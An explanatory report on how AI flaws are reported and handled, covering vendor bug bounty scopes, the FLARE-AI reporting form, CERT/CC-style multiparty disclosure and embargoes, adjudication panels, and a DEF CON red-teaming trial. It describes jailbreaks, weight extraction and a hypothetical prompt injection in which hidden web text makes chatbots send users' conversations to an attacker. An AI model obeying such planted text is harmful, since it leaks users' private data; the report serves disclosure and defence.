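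The other 96 vendors, or 36%, had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. About 40% of all the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and the other vendors with a channel offered only a security contact. 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI problems. Among companies that supply models, 48% mentioned AI problems and 8% had no channel. Among data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

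Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These companies tell people how to report AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and give guidance. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to an ordinary policy without much explanation. The remaining eight, which included OpenAI at the time, do not reward AI reports but offer another channel for them.
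- **Silent (115 vendors).** These companies accept reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI. They may still act on an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy does not mention AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** This group combines the 96 vendors without a channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports, such as Tripadvisor.

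The label "restrictive" is misleading for most companies in that last group, because they have no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Companies rarely refuse reports of AI flaws explicitly, and a reporter is much more likely to find no channel or a policy that leaves unclear whether such flaws are covered.

The researchers also counted how often policies put particular AI problems in or out of scope:

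| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. The counts are small because most vendors say nothing about AI, but they are safer to use than the paper's percentages, which are inconsistent. The paper gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as both 17% and 14%, and the count of one in seven matches the 14% figure.

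Vendors also accept reports of model extraction, the kind of copying used in the Proofpoint attack, by nine to one. Piao and colleagues suggest they do so because their own intellectual property is at stake. The near-even split on harmful or insecure output is harder to interpret, because the category seems to combine offensive text with output that another program might execute unsafely.

Policies that mention AI also tend to promise reporters more. Of these, 65% commit to response times and 67% include a safe harbor, compared with 31% and 18% of the other policies. Companies with mature security teams probably write fuller policies on every subject, so mentioning AI may not be the cause. Together, the figures imply that only about one in five of the 264 vendors offers a safe harbor.

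### Vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws

The most common reason for excluding a problem, given by eight vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues, is that it has no demonstrable impact. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google can't easily judge the harm from a jailbreak because it typically affects only the session of the user who attempts it. This argument is convincing when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing at them, but not when the answer helps the user hurt someone else, as instructions for a weapon would. It also doesn't justify excluding hallucinations in general, because a user who acts on a false answer is harmed by an error they did nothing to cause.

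Seven vendors say that the reported behavior is expected, and sometimes they are right. Microsoft, for example, excludes cases in which its Copilot assistant only simulates running a user's code. A reporter may believe that the code ran on Microsoft's servers when the model has only generated plausible, made-up results. But "expected" can also mean that the company knows about a problem and has decided to accept it. A jailbreak defeats restrictions that the developer deliberately added, so the developer can hardly call the result intended, even if it expects jailbreaks.

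Five vendors cite problems that they cannot reproduce. Brown and Jaycox say that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording is sometimes not enough. Google's staff cannot tell whether they are testing incorrectly, the report is mistaken, or the behavior appears once in a hundred attempts. A company can handle this difficulty by stating the success rate it requires. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) requires certain prompt injections to work at least half the time. That threshold is high. An injection that works on one target in ten would not qualify, but an attacker who tried it on a thousand people could expect about a hundred successes.

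Two vendors exclude flaws that they cannot patch, and Google makes a related argument about jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox write that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and that it is hard to reward only the first reporter of each one because duplicates are hard to identify. These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but the reports are still worth accepting because a company that cannot remove a weakness can monitor it, add a filter or warn users.

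GitHub and three other vendors say the risk is low, and GitHub calls accepting it a trade-off between security and usability. Outsiders have difficulty checking this judgment, and it can become outdated when the product changes. A prompt injection that only makes a chatbot say something silly becomes much more serious once the chatbot can send email.

Companies may also exclude a flaw on the grounds that the model added nothing new. Google (2023) put harmful uses out of scope if other tools already made them possible, such as getting an answer that is already available online. OpenAI's 2026 program also excludes jailbreaks that return information easily found with a search engine. This is sensible for a single fact, but less so if the model combines scattered facts into a working plan and corrects the user's mistakes.

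Google also argues that some reports don't belong in a reward program. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct people with concerns about content to the feedback feature inside each product, because it records the model version and the context of the conversation. Developers need those details, and feedback on a single conversation is suitable for reporting a bad answer. But a researcher who has found a bias across ten thousand conversations needs a way to submit the whole dataset and explain the statistics.

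Google's statement that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", the best-known phrase in this debate, does not support excluding content safety from reporting programs. Piao and colleagues took their paper's title from it and cite it as an example of how vendors justify that exclusion. The statement comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in which Google invites reports of abuse risks in any service that its reward programs cover. Google's point is that it should often keep a feature available and add protections against large-scale misuse, so a problem without a simple patch can still be in scope.

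### The main companies' programs

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have defined which AI flaws they will pay for. Google opened a dedicated AI program in October 2025, described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI launched a safety bounty alongside its existing security bounty on March 25, 2026. Anthropic merged its separate disclosure program into its public bug bounty in May 2026. The Microsoft rules below are for its Copilot bounty as of May 2026.

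| Company | Examples of what the public bounty covers | Jailbreaks | Other harmful or false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account restrictions | Out of scope, with occasional private programs for specific harms | Considered case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Out of scope, with an email address for reports and a separate bounty by application | Out of scope, with an email address for safety issues |
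| Google | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive information, theft of model parameters | Out of scope, with reports through in-product feedback | Out of scope, with reports through in-product feedback |
| Microsoft | Security vulnerabilities in Copilot products | Prompt injections out of scope if they have no security impact on anyone but the attacker | Out of scope, with an "AI derived harm" option in the reporting portal |

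All four companies pay for reports of flaws that let an attacker use an AI product to reach someone else's data or account. Google probably judges a prompt injection by its result. Using one to extract a victim's private information qualifies, but using one to make a model produce forbidden text does not. This would explain why SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope, while Longpre and colleagues found three of Google's four categories of prompt attack in scope.

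OpenAI has moved furthest from the traditional definition of a vulnerability. Its safety bounty accepts problems that do not meet the criteria for a security flaw, including potentially harmful actions by its agents (products that carry out tasks for a user). Reports of such actions must show plausible and material harm. Piao and colleagues classed OpenAI among the companies that offered only an unpaid alternative channel, so that part of their study is now out of date.

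The program still leaves out many behavioral flaws. Outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If a chatbot flattered users so persistently that some of them made bad decisions, a researcher might be able to demonstrate the harm. But fixing the flaw could take months of retraining with an uncertain result, which would probably not count as a discrete step.

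Companies also exclude problems that they are already trying to solve more broadly. Microsoft excludes categories of vulnerability while it investigates general mitigations. Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompts, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if its planned overhaul will fix the problem. These exclusions avoid paying for many variations on one weakness, but a reporter who finds a new and dangerous variation may receive nothing. Neither company gives a date by which its exclusion will end.

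Some restricted programs do pay for jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released. A universal jailbreak works across many different questions. The current version of the program, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for new universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic gives accepted applicants free access to a model and a set of harmful questions, then grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy.

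This design answers several objections to rewarding jailbreaks. The biological subject matter makes the potential harm clear, the fixed questions make results comparable, and requiring jailbreaks to be universal excludes minor variations. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish even a resolved jailbreak without Anthropic's consent. People outside the program can submit universal jailbreaks on the same subject through Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form.

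None of the four companies has a comparable program for bias, misinformation and other problems with ordinary answers. In the wider sample, Piao and colleagues found that only 5% of vendors accept content safety problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation as vulnerability reports, although these make up 41% of the publicly reported incidents they studied. Press coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, since a chatbot's offensive reply makes an easier news story than a quiet data leak. The researchers recommend dedicated reporting channels and tracking of trends, but do not insist that vendors put these problems in scope.

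People can send such reports to the alternative channels at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but those channels may not come with the commitments of a bug bounty. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but its policy does not make clear whether that promise covers reports about a model's behavior sent to the separate email address.

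## What a report contains and who receives it

A reporter who knows that a developer will consider a flaw still has to fill in the developer's form, and often several other organizations' forms. Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form, FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, then showed early versions of the form to people who send and receive reports.

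### Twelve reporting systems compared

Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). Three belong to the security organizations CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The other five specialize in AI problems at any company. They include the AI Incident Database, which gathers cases from the news, and an OECD framework that some governments use internally but that has no public form yet.

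The forms vary widely in length. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, 4 of them required, while MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems has 53, with 15 required. CISA requires the most answers, between 18 and 20. A longer form doesn't always collect more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 of the kinds the researchers looked for, and the OECD's 29 fields cover 21.

Three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous, nine have a way to make a flaw public, and eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organizations. Those eight include Anthropic, Google and one of OpenAI's two systems, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers in practice share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

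Between June and August 2025 the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people at AI developers, four at coordination bodies and three at bug bounty platforms. The largest group was 14 academics, 12 of them from the researchers' own universities. Most of the organizations were North American or European, and the researchers did not consult ordinary chatbot users as a group. The form therefore probably suits established recipients and expert testers better than a member of the public who wants to report one bad answer.

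The researchers identified five problems from the survey and these conversations. Reporters struggle to find the right channel. They can't easily tell what it accepts, and organizations classify the same problem under different headings. Many forms leave out details that engineers need. A report usually stays with the organization that received it, so the reporter has to repeat the work for every other affected company. Finally, few reporting systems explain what to do about material that is illegal even to possess.

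Reports lack some details that more questions would supply. Developers wanted more information, but security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting.

### What the FLARE-AI form asks

FLARE-AI opens with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. A yes to the question about abuse material stops the normal process. The answers about harm and intent sort the report into one of four types, apparently as follows:

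| | Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | No bad intent involved |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has already occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

A hidden instruction that could make an email assistant leak private messages would be a vulnerability until someone used it, and a security incident after that.

Even experts may answer these questions differently. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about recovering part of the weights of two OpenAI models through the company's programming interface. It lists the harm as having already occurred, although its text describes a test. OpenAI might well regard any loss of its weights as harm, but another reporter could have filed the same finding as a vulnerability. The choice matters if recipients use it to decide which reports to read first.

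The six required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and the time. The researchers made contact details optional after hearing that requiring them discouraged anonymous reports, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to reveal who the reporter is. But the developer can't ask follow-up questions of a reporter who leaves no contact details, or agree on a publication date with them.

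A full report has up to 30 fields, many of which appear only after certain answers. If an attacker could use the flaw, the form adds questions about the access they would need and their possible goals. Selecting "psychological" harm opens a list of more specific harms, such as harassment. Naming a product brings up links to its maker's policies, so that the reporter can identify a rule the system may have broken. The researchers changed the heading of that part from "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the first version seemed to make the reporter admit wrongdoing.

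The form also has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society. Academics had pointed out that a flaw such as flattery might look minor in one conversation but do serious damage across a population.

Statistical evidence and steps for reproducing the flaw are both optional, so a user who has seen something worrying can report it in a few minutes. But someone can also report a biased hiring model without saying how many applications they tested, and the developer will then have to ask for the data or collect its own.

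The finished report is a file in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. A second version, in JSON-LD, also records how the pieces relate, such as which developer makes the affected model. A recipient's software can then copy the model name, severity and description into its own records. Longpre and colleagues designed the file to convert into the formats used by CERT/CC, the CVE list and the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of AI failures.

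Even when labels are converted correctly between databases, people may mean different things by them. Academics who commented on the form couldn't tell whether "autonomy" meant people's freedom to make choices or a model's ability to act by itself, so counts under that label in two databases could cover different problems.

### Details that affect triage

Triage means deciding which reports to handle first and who should handle them. Developers told the researchers that for this they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was. Most existing forms collect only the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

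The sample report on OpenAI's weights shows the danger of getting the version wrong. Its title names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the reporter describes extracting complete weight matrices from two other models, ada and babbage. An engineer who relied on the title could test the wrong model and conclude that the attack doesn't work.

How the reporter accessed the model helps show who can fix the problem. A developer may apply filters and instructions on its own website that are absent when another company connects to the model through the programming interface. If a flaw appears only in that company's product, the company may have caused it, and the model may not need to change. Developers also asked for a way to identify the exact session so they could find the conversation in their logs. They wanted to know the reporter's country because some legal duties, including those under the EU's Digital Services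 Act, depend on it.

A report is more urgent if the flaw is already public. A developer that receives a private report can take time to test a careful repair. If the reporter has posted the method on social media, attackers can use it that day, and a quick partial defense may be more useful than a better one next month. Recipients called it critical to know whether a flaw had been published, but among the 12 systems, only CERT/CC and Google asked about this on their forms. FLARE-AI has optional fields for whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to, and when.

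### Why reports of child sexual abuse material go elsewhere

A reporter's best evidence is usually a copy of what the system produced. If an image generator has produced sexual images of a child, holding or sending a copy may be illegal, whatever the reporter's purpose. A reporting system that accepted the file would also pass it on to everyone who receives the report.

FLARE-AI therefore blocks these reports and directs people to specialized bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Child safety experts said some reporters would choose another category, such as "harms to children" or "human rights", so the researchers made the warning appear there too. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material in its form, although Google's program sends people to a separate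 page for reporting illegal content.

Because the report is blocked and goes to an outside authority instead, the developer may not learn promptly that its model can produce this material. To address this, the child safety experts proposed that the reporter send the evidence to the authority and file a separate report that names the model but contains no images or prompts. Longpre and colleagues discuss the proposal, but the system they describe still excludes such reports.

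### Delivering the report

By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store what a reporter writes. Reporters can download the report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. The system preselects likely recipients based on the reporter's answers. A report about a particular model would go to its developer, and one about harm that has already happened would also go to an incident database. Reporters can change the selection before sending.

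A public database shouldn't receive the working details of an unfixed flaw, since that could amount to publishing them. Longpre and colleagues plan for access controls that give developers the full technical report but give incident databases only the information meant for the public.

Sending one report to many companies is quick, but it doesn't get them to agree on when to publish. CERT/CC's *Interactions Between the RM and EM Models* recommends negotiating the date as early as possible, and allows talks to begin before the recipient has seen the report. A FLARE-AI report can include a request for secrecy, but a recipient that gets the request along with the details can read them and still decline to keep them secret.

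### One flaw in five products

The order of notification matters most for a transferable flaw, which is one that affects more than one developer's systems. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in a web page can make chatbot A send a user's conversation to an attacker. The same text works on chatbots B and C, which belong to rival companies. It also works on D, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and on E, a customer-service assistant that another company built on D.

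A, B, C and D form what CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls a horizontal supply chain, in which several makers have the same weakness and each must create its own fix. D and E form a vertical one, because E's maker depends on D's developer for a new version of the model. CERT/CC considers horizontal cases rare in ordinary software, but they can be very large. A weakness in how Android apps handled secure connections affected more than 23,000 apps, and CERT/CC had to coordinate with thousands of vendors.

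Horizontal cases may be much more common in AI. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that flaws often transfer, so an attack on one system will probably succeed on another, but they don't measure how often this happens. The researcher in the example would therefore need to test the other systems, where their rules allow it, or ask someone else to check.

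The researcher should also read the terms of A's bug bounty before submitting anything. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* notes that many bounty programs work like non-disclosure agreements, and that in some of them a reporter who breaks the terms can lose a promised protection from legal action. If A's terms prohibit the researcher from discussing the flaw with anyone else, reporting to A first could prevent the researcher from warning B, C and D.

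The researcher would then propose a publication date to the developers of A, B, C and D, and send all four the report at about the same time. Each has to create a fix, so telling one of them late would delay the whole case or leave that developer's users exposed. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* recommends telling developers who create fixes early, and the businesses that depend on those developers later.

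E's maker would normally be told next, once D's developer has a new model to offer. But E's maker may be able to protect its customers sooner, for example by stopping the assistant from sending information to outside websites. CERT/CC sometimes brings service providers in early when they can put a defense in place before a fix exists. It also raises the question of whether this is fair to similar businesses that get no warning.

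D's developer doesn't know everyone who has downloaded the model, so it can't warn them all privately. The users it can't reach will learn of the flaw when it becomes public. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats a large number of people relying on unknown downstream products as an argument for a shorter period of secrecy.

The developers may also work at different speeds. If B insists on publishing as soon as its fix is ready, the others can work to B's date, or the researcher can delay telling B until the others are nearly finished. The researcher could also leave B out until publication, but B's users would then face a public attack with no fix available, and CERT/CC considers this nearly always the worst choice.

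Under CERT/CC's *Early Termination*, the group can also publish once enough vendors have fixes, even if some do not. CERT/CC gives no formula for "enough", but suggests considering the market share of the vendors that are ready, how fixes reach users, and any danger to critical infrastructure or public safety. If A, B and C serve most of the affected people and D needs months to retrain its model, waiting for D might expose more people than it protects.

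### When one company publishes early

An embargo is an agreement not to publish before a set date. Under CERT/CC's rules, if one party publishes the flaw early, whether deliberately or by mistake, the embargo ends immediately for everyone. It also ends if an unconnected researcher discovers the flaw and publishes it.

A and C should then release their fixes, or any advice they have if the fixes aren't ready. Even a short statement that a company is working on the problem helps customers decide what to do. D's developer can warn the people who use its model. E's maker is in the worst position, because it may be hearing of the flaw for the first time and may have to turn off part of its product.

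The embargo should also end early if there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw, even if nobody has published it. Secrecy is meant to keep the flaw from attackers, so it does little good once they know about it.

If one participant announces that it is leaving an embargo but does not disclose the flaw, the embargo continues among the others. They should stop sending that participant information about the case. CERT/CC still expects it to keep quiet, but an embargo is an informal agreement with no legal penalty for leaving. CERT/CC advises against punishing suspected leakers, although the others can choose not to work with the departing participant again.

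CERT/CC relies heavily on that prospect. Its *Response Pacing and Synchronization* treats disclosure as a repeated game, in which a company that publishes early may be left out of the next case. This gives B a reason to wait, and the largest AI developers are likely to meet in such cases repeatedly. But excluding B also leaves B's users unprotected in the next case, so the threat is harder to carry out against a company with hundreds of millions of users than against a small one.

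The chance of a leak also rises with the number of participants. In CERT/CC's illustration, each party has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking, so the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with 10 parties, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about flaws in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and on the same assumption the chance would have been about 81%. The calculation assumes that all parties are equally careful, which is not true of any real group, but it explains why CERT/CC wants embargoes to be short and to include as few parties as the repair requires.

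### The Vultron protocol

CERT/CC has tried to define this kind of coordination precisely enough for software to help with it. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out a protocol for disclosure cases that involve several parties. A shared protocol would let one organization use its case-tracking system to notify another that it has accepted a report or wants a later publication date, even if the two use different tools.

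CERT/CC's *Vultron Process Models* divides a case into three linked processes:

- **Report management.** Each participant receives the report, judges whether it is valid, and accepts or postpones the work before eventually closing it. A can be working on the flaw while B has postponed it.
- **Embargo management.** A participant proposes an end date, and the others accept or reject it. Once an embargo is active, anyone can propose a new date, but the existing one stays in force until the parties agree on a change or end the embargo.
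- **Case state.** For each vendor, this records whether the vendor knows about the flaw, has a fix ready and has seen the fix deployed. For the case as a whole, it records whether the flaw is public, whether working attack code is public and whether attacks are happening.

A vendor's three steps happen in order, so it can be at any of four stages, from not knowing about the flaw to having deployed the fix. At each stage, there may or may not be publication, public attack code or attacks, which gives eight combinations and 32 possible situations in total. Three weeks into the example, A might have a fix ready while E's maker still doesn't know about the flaw, with no publication, public attack code or attacks. If the hidden text then appears online, the flaw becomes public for all five companies at once, and the embargo ends.

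Vultron also has a rule for when the two sides propose embargoes of different lengths. Under CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes*, the shorter embargo takes effect and the longer one becomes a request for an extension. If the researcher offers A 45 days but A's policy states 90, the embargo lasts 45 days unless the researcher agrees to extend it. CERT/CC explains this by treating an embargo as a series of one-day agreements. Both sides are willing to keep the flaw secret on each of the first 45 days, but after that only A is.

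The rule generally favors reporters, who tend to want shorter embargoes. CERT/CC defends it on the practical ground that a reporter doesn't have to share the flaw at all. A developer that wants 90 days may get none if it rejects 45, but if it accepts, it can use those 45 days to negotiate for more.

Vultron isn't ready to run real cases. In mid-2026 CERT/CC still described it as a research project and a work in progress. CERT/CC intends it to connect existing services, such as HackerOne and CERT/CC's own case-handling platform, VINCE, rather than replace them.

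Vultron also records a vendor's fix as either ready or not. That distinction would be hard to apply to a case like Cylance's, where the vendor and CERT/CC disagreed about whether the patch solved the problem.

### The case for and against a central coordinator

If the researcher in the example manages the case alone, the researcher and the five companies form 15 pairs who might need to talk to each other. CERT/CC gives the formula as *N*(*N* − 1)/2 for *N* participants. A coordinator who speaks to each of the six participants separately needs only six conversations. With 50 companies, there would be 1,275 pairs, but a coordinator would need only 51 conversations.

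A coordinator also saves reporters from filing the same report many times. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Researchers who dislike that work may report to only one company, leaving the others exposed. A body such as CERT/CC can also pass on a report without naming the reporter, which helps if the developer has threatened people before.

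The main security objection to a central collection of unfixed flaws is that it is valuable to attackers. One break-in could give them many attacks, and a transferable flaw could work against several companies at once. AI makes this worse in some cases, because a stolen report may contain a prompt that the thief can paste into a chatbot. Ordinary software reports can also include working attack code, but using it often takes more skill.

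Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and FLARE-AI addresses it by not storing reports centrally. That protects reporters who only download a file. But if a reporter chooses 12 recipients, an attacker could obtain the report by breaking into any of their systems. CERT/CC's advice to limit an embargo to the smallest necessary group is therefore a good reason not to select every plausible recipient.

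The promise not to store reports may also be hard to keep as the system grows. The paper describes functions that would let recipients search for reports, export them in bulk and send status updates to reporters. It isn't clear how a service could offer all of these without keeping some copies or relying on another organization to keep them. An operator that adds these functions will need to decide what to store, who can read it and when to delete it.

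Coordinators also have limited capacity, and CERT/CC says they often have to choose which cases to take. Security researchers consulted about FLARE-AI warned that reports with slightly different prompts for the same flaw could flood the system, and suggested software that matches reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Without something similar, a coordinator could spend its time sorting duplicates while developers wait for the cases that need coordination. Large companies may also benefit more than small ones from machine-readable reports, because they can afford to connect their own systems to them.

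A central coordinator therefore looks most useful for flaws that affect more than one company. When a flaw affects a single product and its developer responds to reports, involving another organization creates an extra copy of the report and may cause delay. Routing every report through one body would increase the risk for all of them, although only some need coordination between companies.

### FLARE-AI in use

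The evidence so far that FLARE-AI works comes from early user sessions, in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had previously found. They found ambiguous terms, questions with no "unknown" option and no place to explain the files they uploaded, so the FLARE-AI team changed the form. These sessions show that the form became easier to use, but they didn't test whether people report more flaws with it, whether developers sort the reports faster or whether more flaws get fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave those comparisons with existing systems to future work.

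FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on July 1, 2026. Anyone could complete a report and download it, but Zhu and colleagues said that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly and that delivery was not fully active. The screen therefore listed more recipients than the system could send reports to.

CERT/CC appears to be one of the connected organizations. Later in July, Carnegie Mellon University announced that FLARE-AI could send reports to VINCE. CERT/CC staff will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security response team at CERT/CC's parent institute, said they could also issue CVE numbers and public notes. For the cases CERT/CC accepts, this would add the checking and negotiation that a web form can't provide.

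WIRED covered the launch, according to CSET's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public count of the reports sent through FLARE-AI, the flaws developers have fixed as a result, or the recipients that have joined since July.

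## Checking a report and settling disputes

After a developer receives a report, someone has to decide whether it describes a real flaw. With an AI model, the answer often depends on statistics, and the developer may be the only one with the records needed to settle it. Cattell and colleagues propose a procedure for these cases, with an appeal to outsiders as the last step. The organizers of a 2024 hacking competition tried part of it.

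### From submission to decision

To file a report, the reporter submits at least one example of an input and the output that the model should not have produced. The reporter also explains how the output contradicts the developer's declared intent and scope, and says whether the problem looks one-off or systematic.

The developer first checks whether the examples in the report support its claim. If someone reports that a hiring model ranks women lower than men, but the attached rankings show no such gap, the developer rejects the report on technical grounds.

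Next, the developer compares the reported behavior with the model card. It can reject the report if the behavior is out of scope or intended. For example, a complaint that a malware detector blocks adware fails if the card lists adware as malicious.

The developer can also object that the examples, though they support the claim, are too few or unrepresentative. It can then reject the report or ask for more data. Asking is often fairer, because someone who stopped after 50 examples may not have known how many the developer would want.

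An accepted flaw would get an entry in a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modeled on the CVE list. The system would also rerun the reporter's examples periodically.

Cattell and colleagues also want the reported examples to go into the developer's training data, which can make this retesting unreliable. A model trained on those examples may pass a retest that uses them and still fail on similar inputs. A sound retest needs new examples of the same kind that the developer has not used in training. A neutral body could write them and keep them private.

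### Why the developer should not have the last word

A reporter could appeal any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. Software security has some precedents. MITRE hears disputes over CVE numbers, and Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer appeals or mediation to people who submit reports through them. But Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that their panel departs significantly from the CVE rules. They think a developer should not have sole authority to decide whether a flaw exists, especially when nobody else can verify it.

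If a software maker wrongly rejects a report, the reporter can publish it, and other people who have the product can test the claim. Publication is less useful when the dispute is about rates. Suppose a researcher submits 400 invented job applications to a hiring model and finds a bias against women. The company replies that its records of two million real applications show no bias. It says it can't release them because they contain personal data, so readers can't tell whether it is right.

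The panel could examine the records in confidence. If the records disproved the report, the company could clear itself without publishing them. Otherwise, the panel would recognize the flaw and the company would have to start dealing with it. The panel and the company would decide together whether the reporter could see the data.

The reporter might therefore lose because of evidence they can't inspect. The company could also select favorable records, just as a reporter can select unfavorable answers. The panel would need to choose the period and the type of application itself, and draw a random sample from the full records. In the paper's example of confidential cooperation, researchers privately reported a flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI and published after 90 days. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure without a panel, so it doesn't show how a panel's review would work.

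More data can't settle every dispute, because a developer's promises may conflict. Suppose a company says that its moderation model treats political groups equally and also enforces a rule against harassment. If one group breaks the rule far more often, consistent enforcement will remove more of that group's posts. The panel would have to decide what the company meant by equal treatment.

Cattell and colleagues expect developers and reporters to resolve most cases directly. They suggest that the outside experts that policymakers want to audit AI systems could also serve as the panel. This would avoid the need to set up another body, but an auditor who had certified a model as unbiased should not judge a report that it is biased. The panel would have no power over a developer that had not agreed to the process.

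### Nine unsafe answers in 300

Suppose a developer states that at most 1% of its chatbot's answers to a defined range of medical questions are unsafe. A reporter draws 300 questions at random from that range and gets nine unsafe answers, or 3%.

If the true rate were exactly 1%, the reporter would get three unsafe answers on average, but the number would vary from test to test. The chance of getting nine or more is 1 minus the chance of getting eight or fewer:

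P(X ≥ 9) = 1 − Σ C(300, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(300−k), summed over k = 0 to 8

This comes to about 0.0036, or 0.4%, which means that a model that only just met the claim would do this badly in about one test in 280. The figure is not the probability that the developer's claim is true. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 1.4% to 5.6%, so the reporter has a strong case.

Suppose the reporter actually asked 3,000 questions, got the same nine unsafe answers, and submitted them with 291 of the safe ones. The report would look identical, but the observed rate would be 0.3%. At a true rate of 1%, the reporter should have seen about 30 unsafe answers, so the full results support the developer's claim.

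A complete log of the reporter's prompts and the model's answers exposes this, because anyone checking the report can count 3,000 attempts. It can also show that the reporter kept asking questions until the count looked bad and then stopped. But a log covers only tests run through the logging system. A reporter could try questions from a second account, or on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and then enter mainly the ones that worked.

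The panel can guard against this by drawing 300 new questions. If the model's true rate of unsafe answers is 3%, there is only about a 2% chance of getting three or fewer. The same test is useful after a repair, because a result that low would be good evidence that the rate had fallen.

False alarms can also come from honest reporters. If 200 people each ask 300 questions of a model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time, there is about an even chance that at least one person will see nine or more unsafe answers. That person may be the only one who files a report. The developer can't tell from that report alone that the other 199 people found nothing unusual, so testing a fresh sample is worthwhile even when nobody suspects cheating.

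The result also depends on who decides what counts as unsafe. If the panel considers three of the nine answers acceptable, six remain. A model with a true rate of 1% would produce six or more unsafe answers about 8% of the time, so six is much weaker evidence than nine. The outcome of a dispute may depend on a few borderline answers, or on whether the questions resemble those that patients ask.

### The DEF CON trial

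In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas competed to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, which was meant to test the process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The organizers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, which gave participants plenty to disprove. A panel of reviewers then judged whether each reported problem was important, supported by the evidence, and inconsistent with the card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. In spot checks, the reviewers found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

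The reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common problem was that the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure, with no evidence that it was systematic. One example would often be enough for a software vulnerability, which many participants were used to reporting.

During the first day, the reviewers changed the rules to offer $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then submitted so many individual jailbreaks that the reviewers stopped paying $50 for them at the end of that day. After that, a jailbreak earned an award only if it demonstrated a more general failure and qualified for the $500.

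One security engineer was frustrated when the reviewers rejected his first single examples, and again when they stopped accepting individual jailbreaks. After several discussions with them, he won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all payouts. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards and the later, stricter rule. They recommend rewarding single examples, with limits.

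Systematic flaws were still rare. Subtracting the bonus from the total leaves $6,400, enough for at most 12 awards of $500 across 200 reports.

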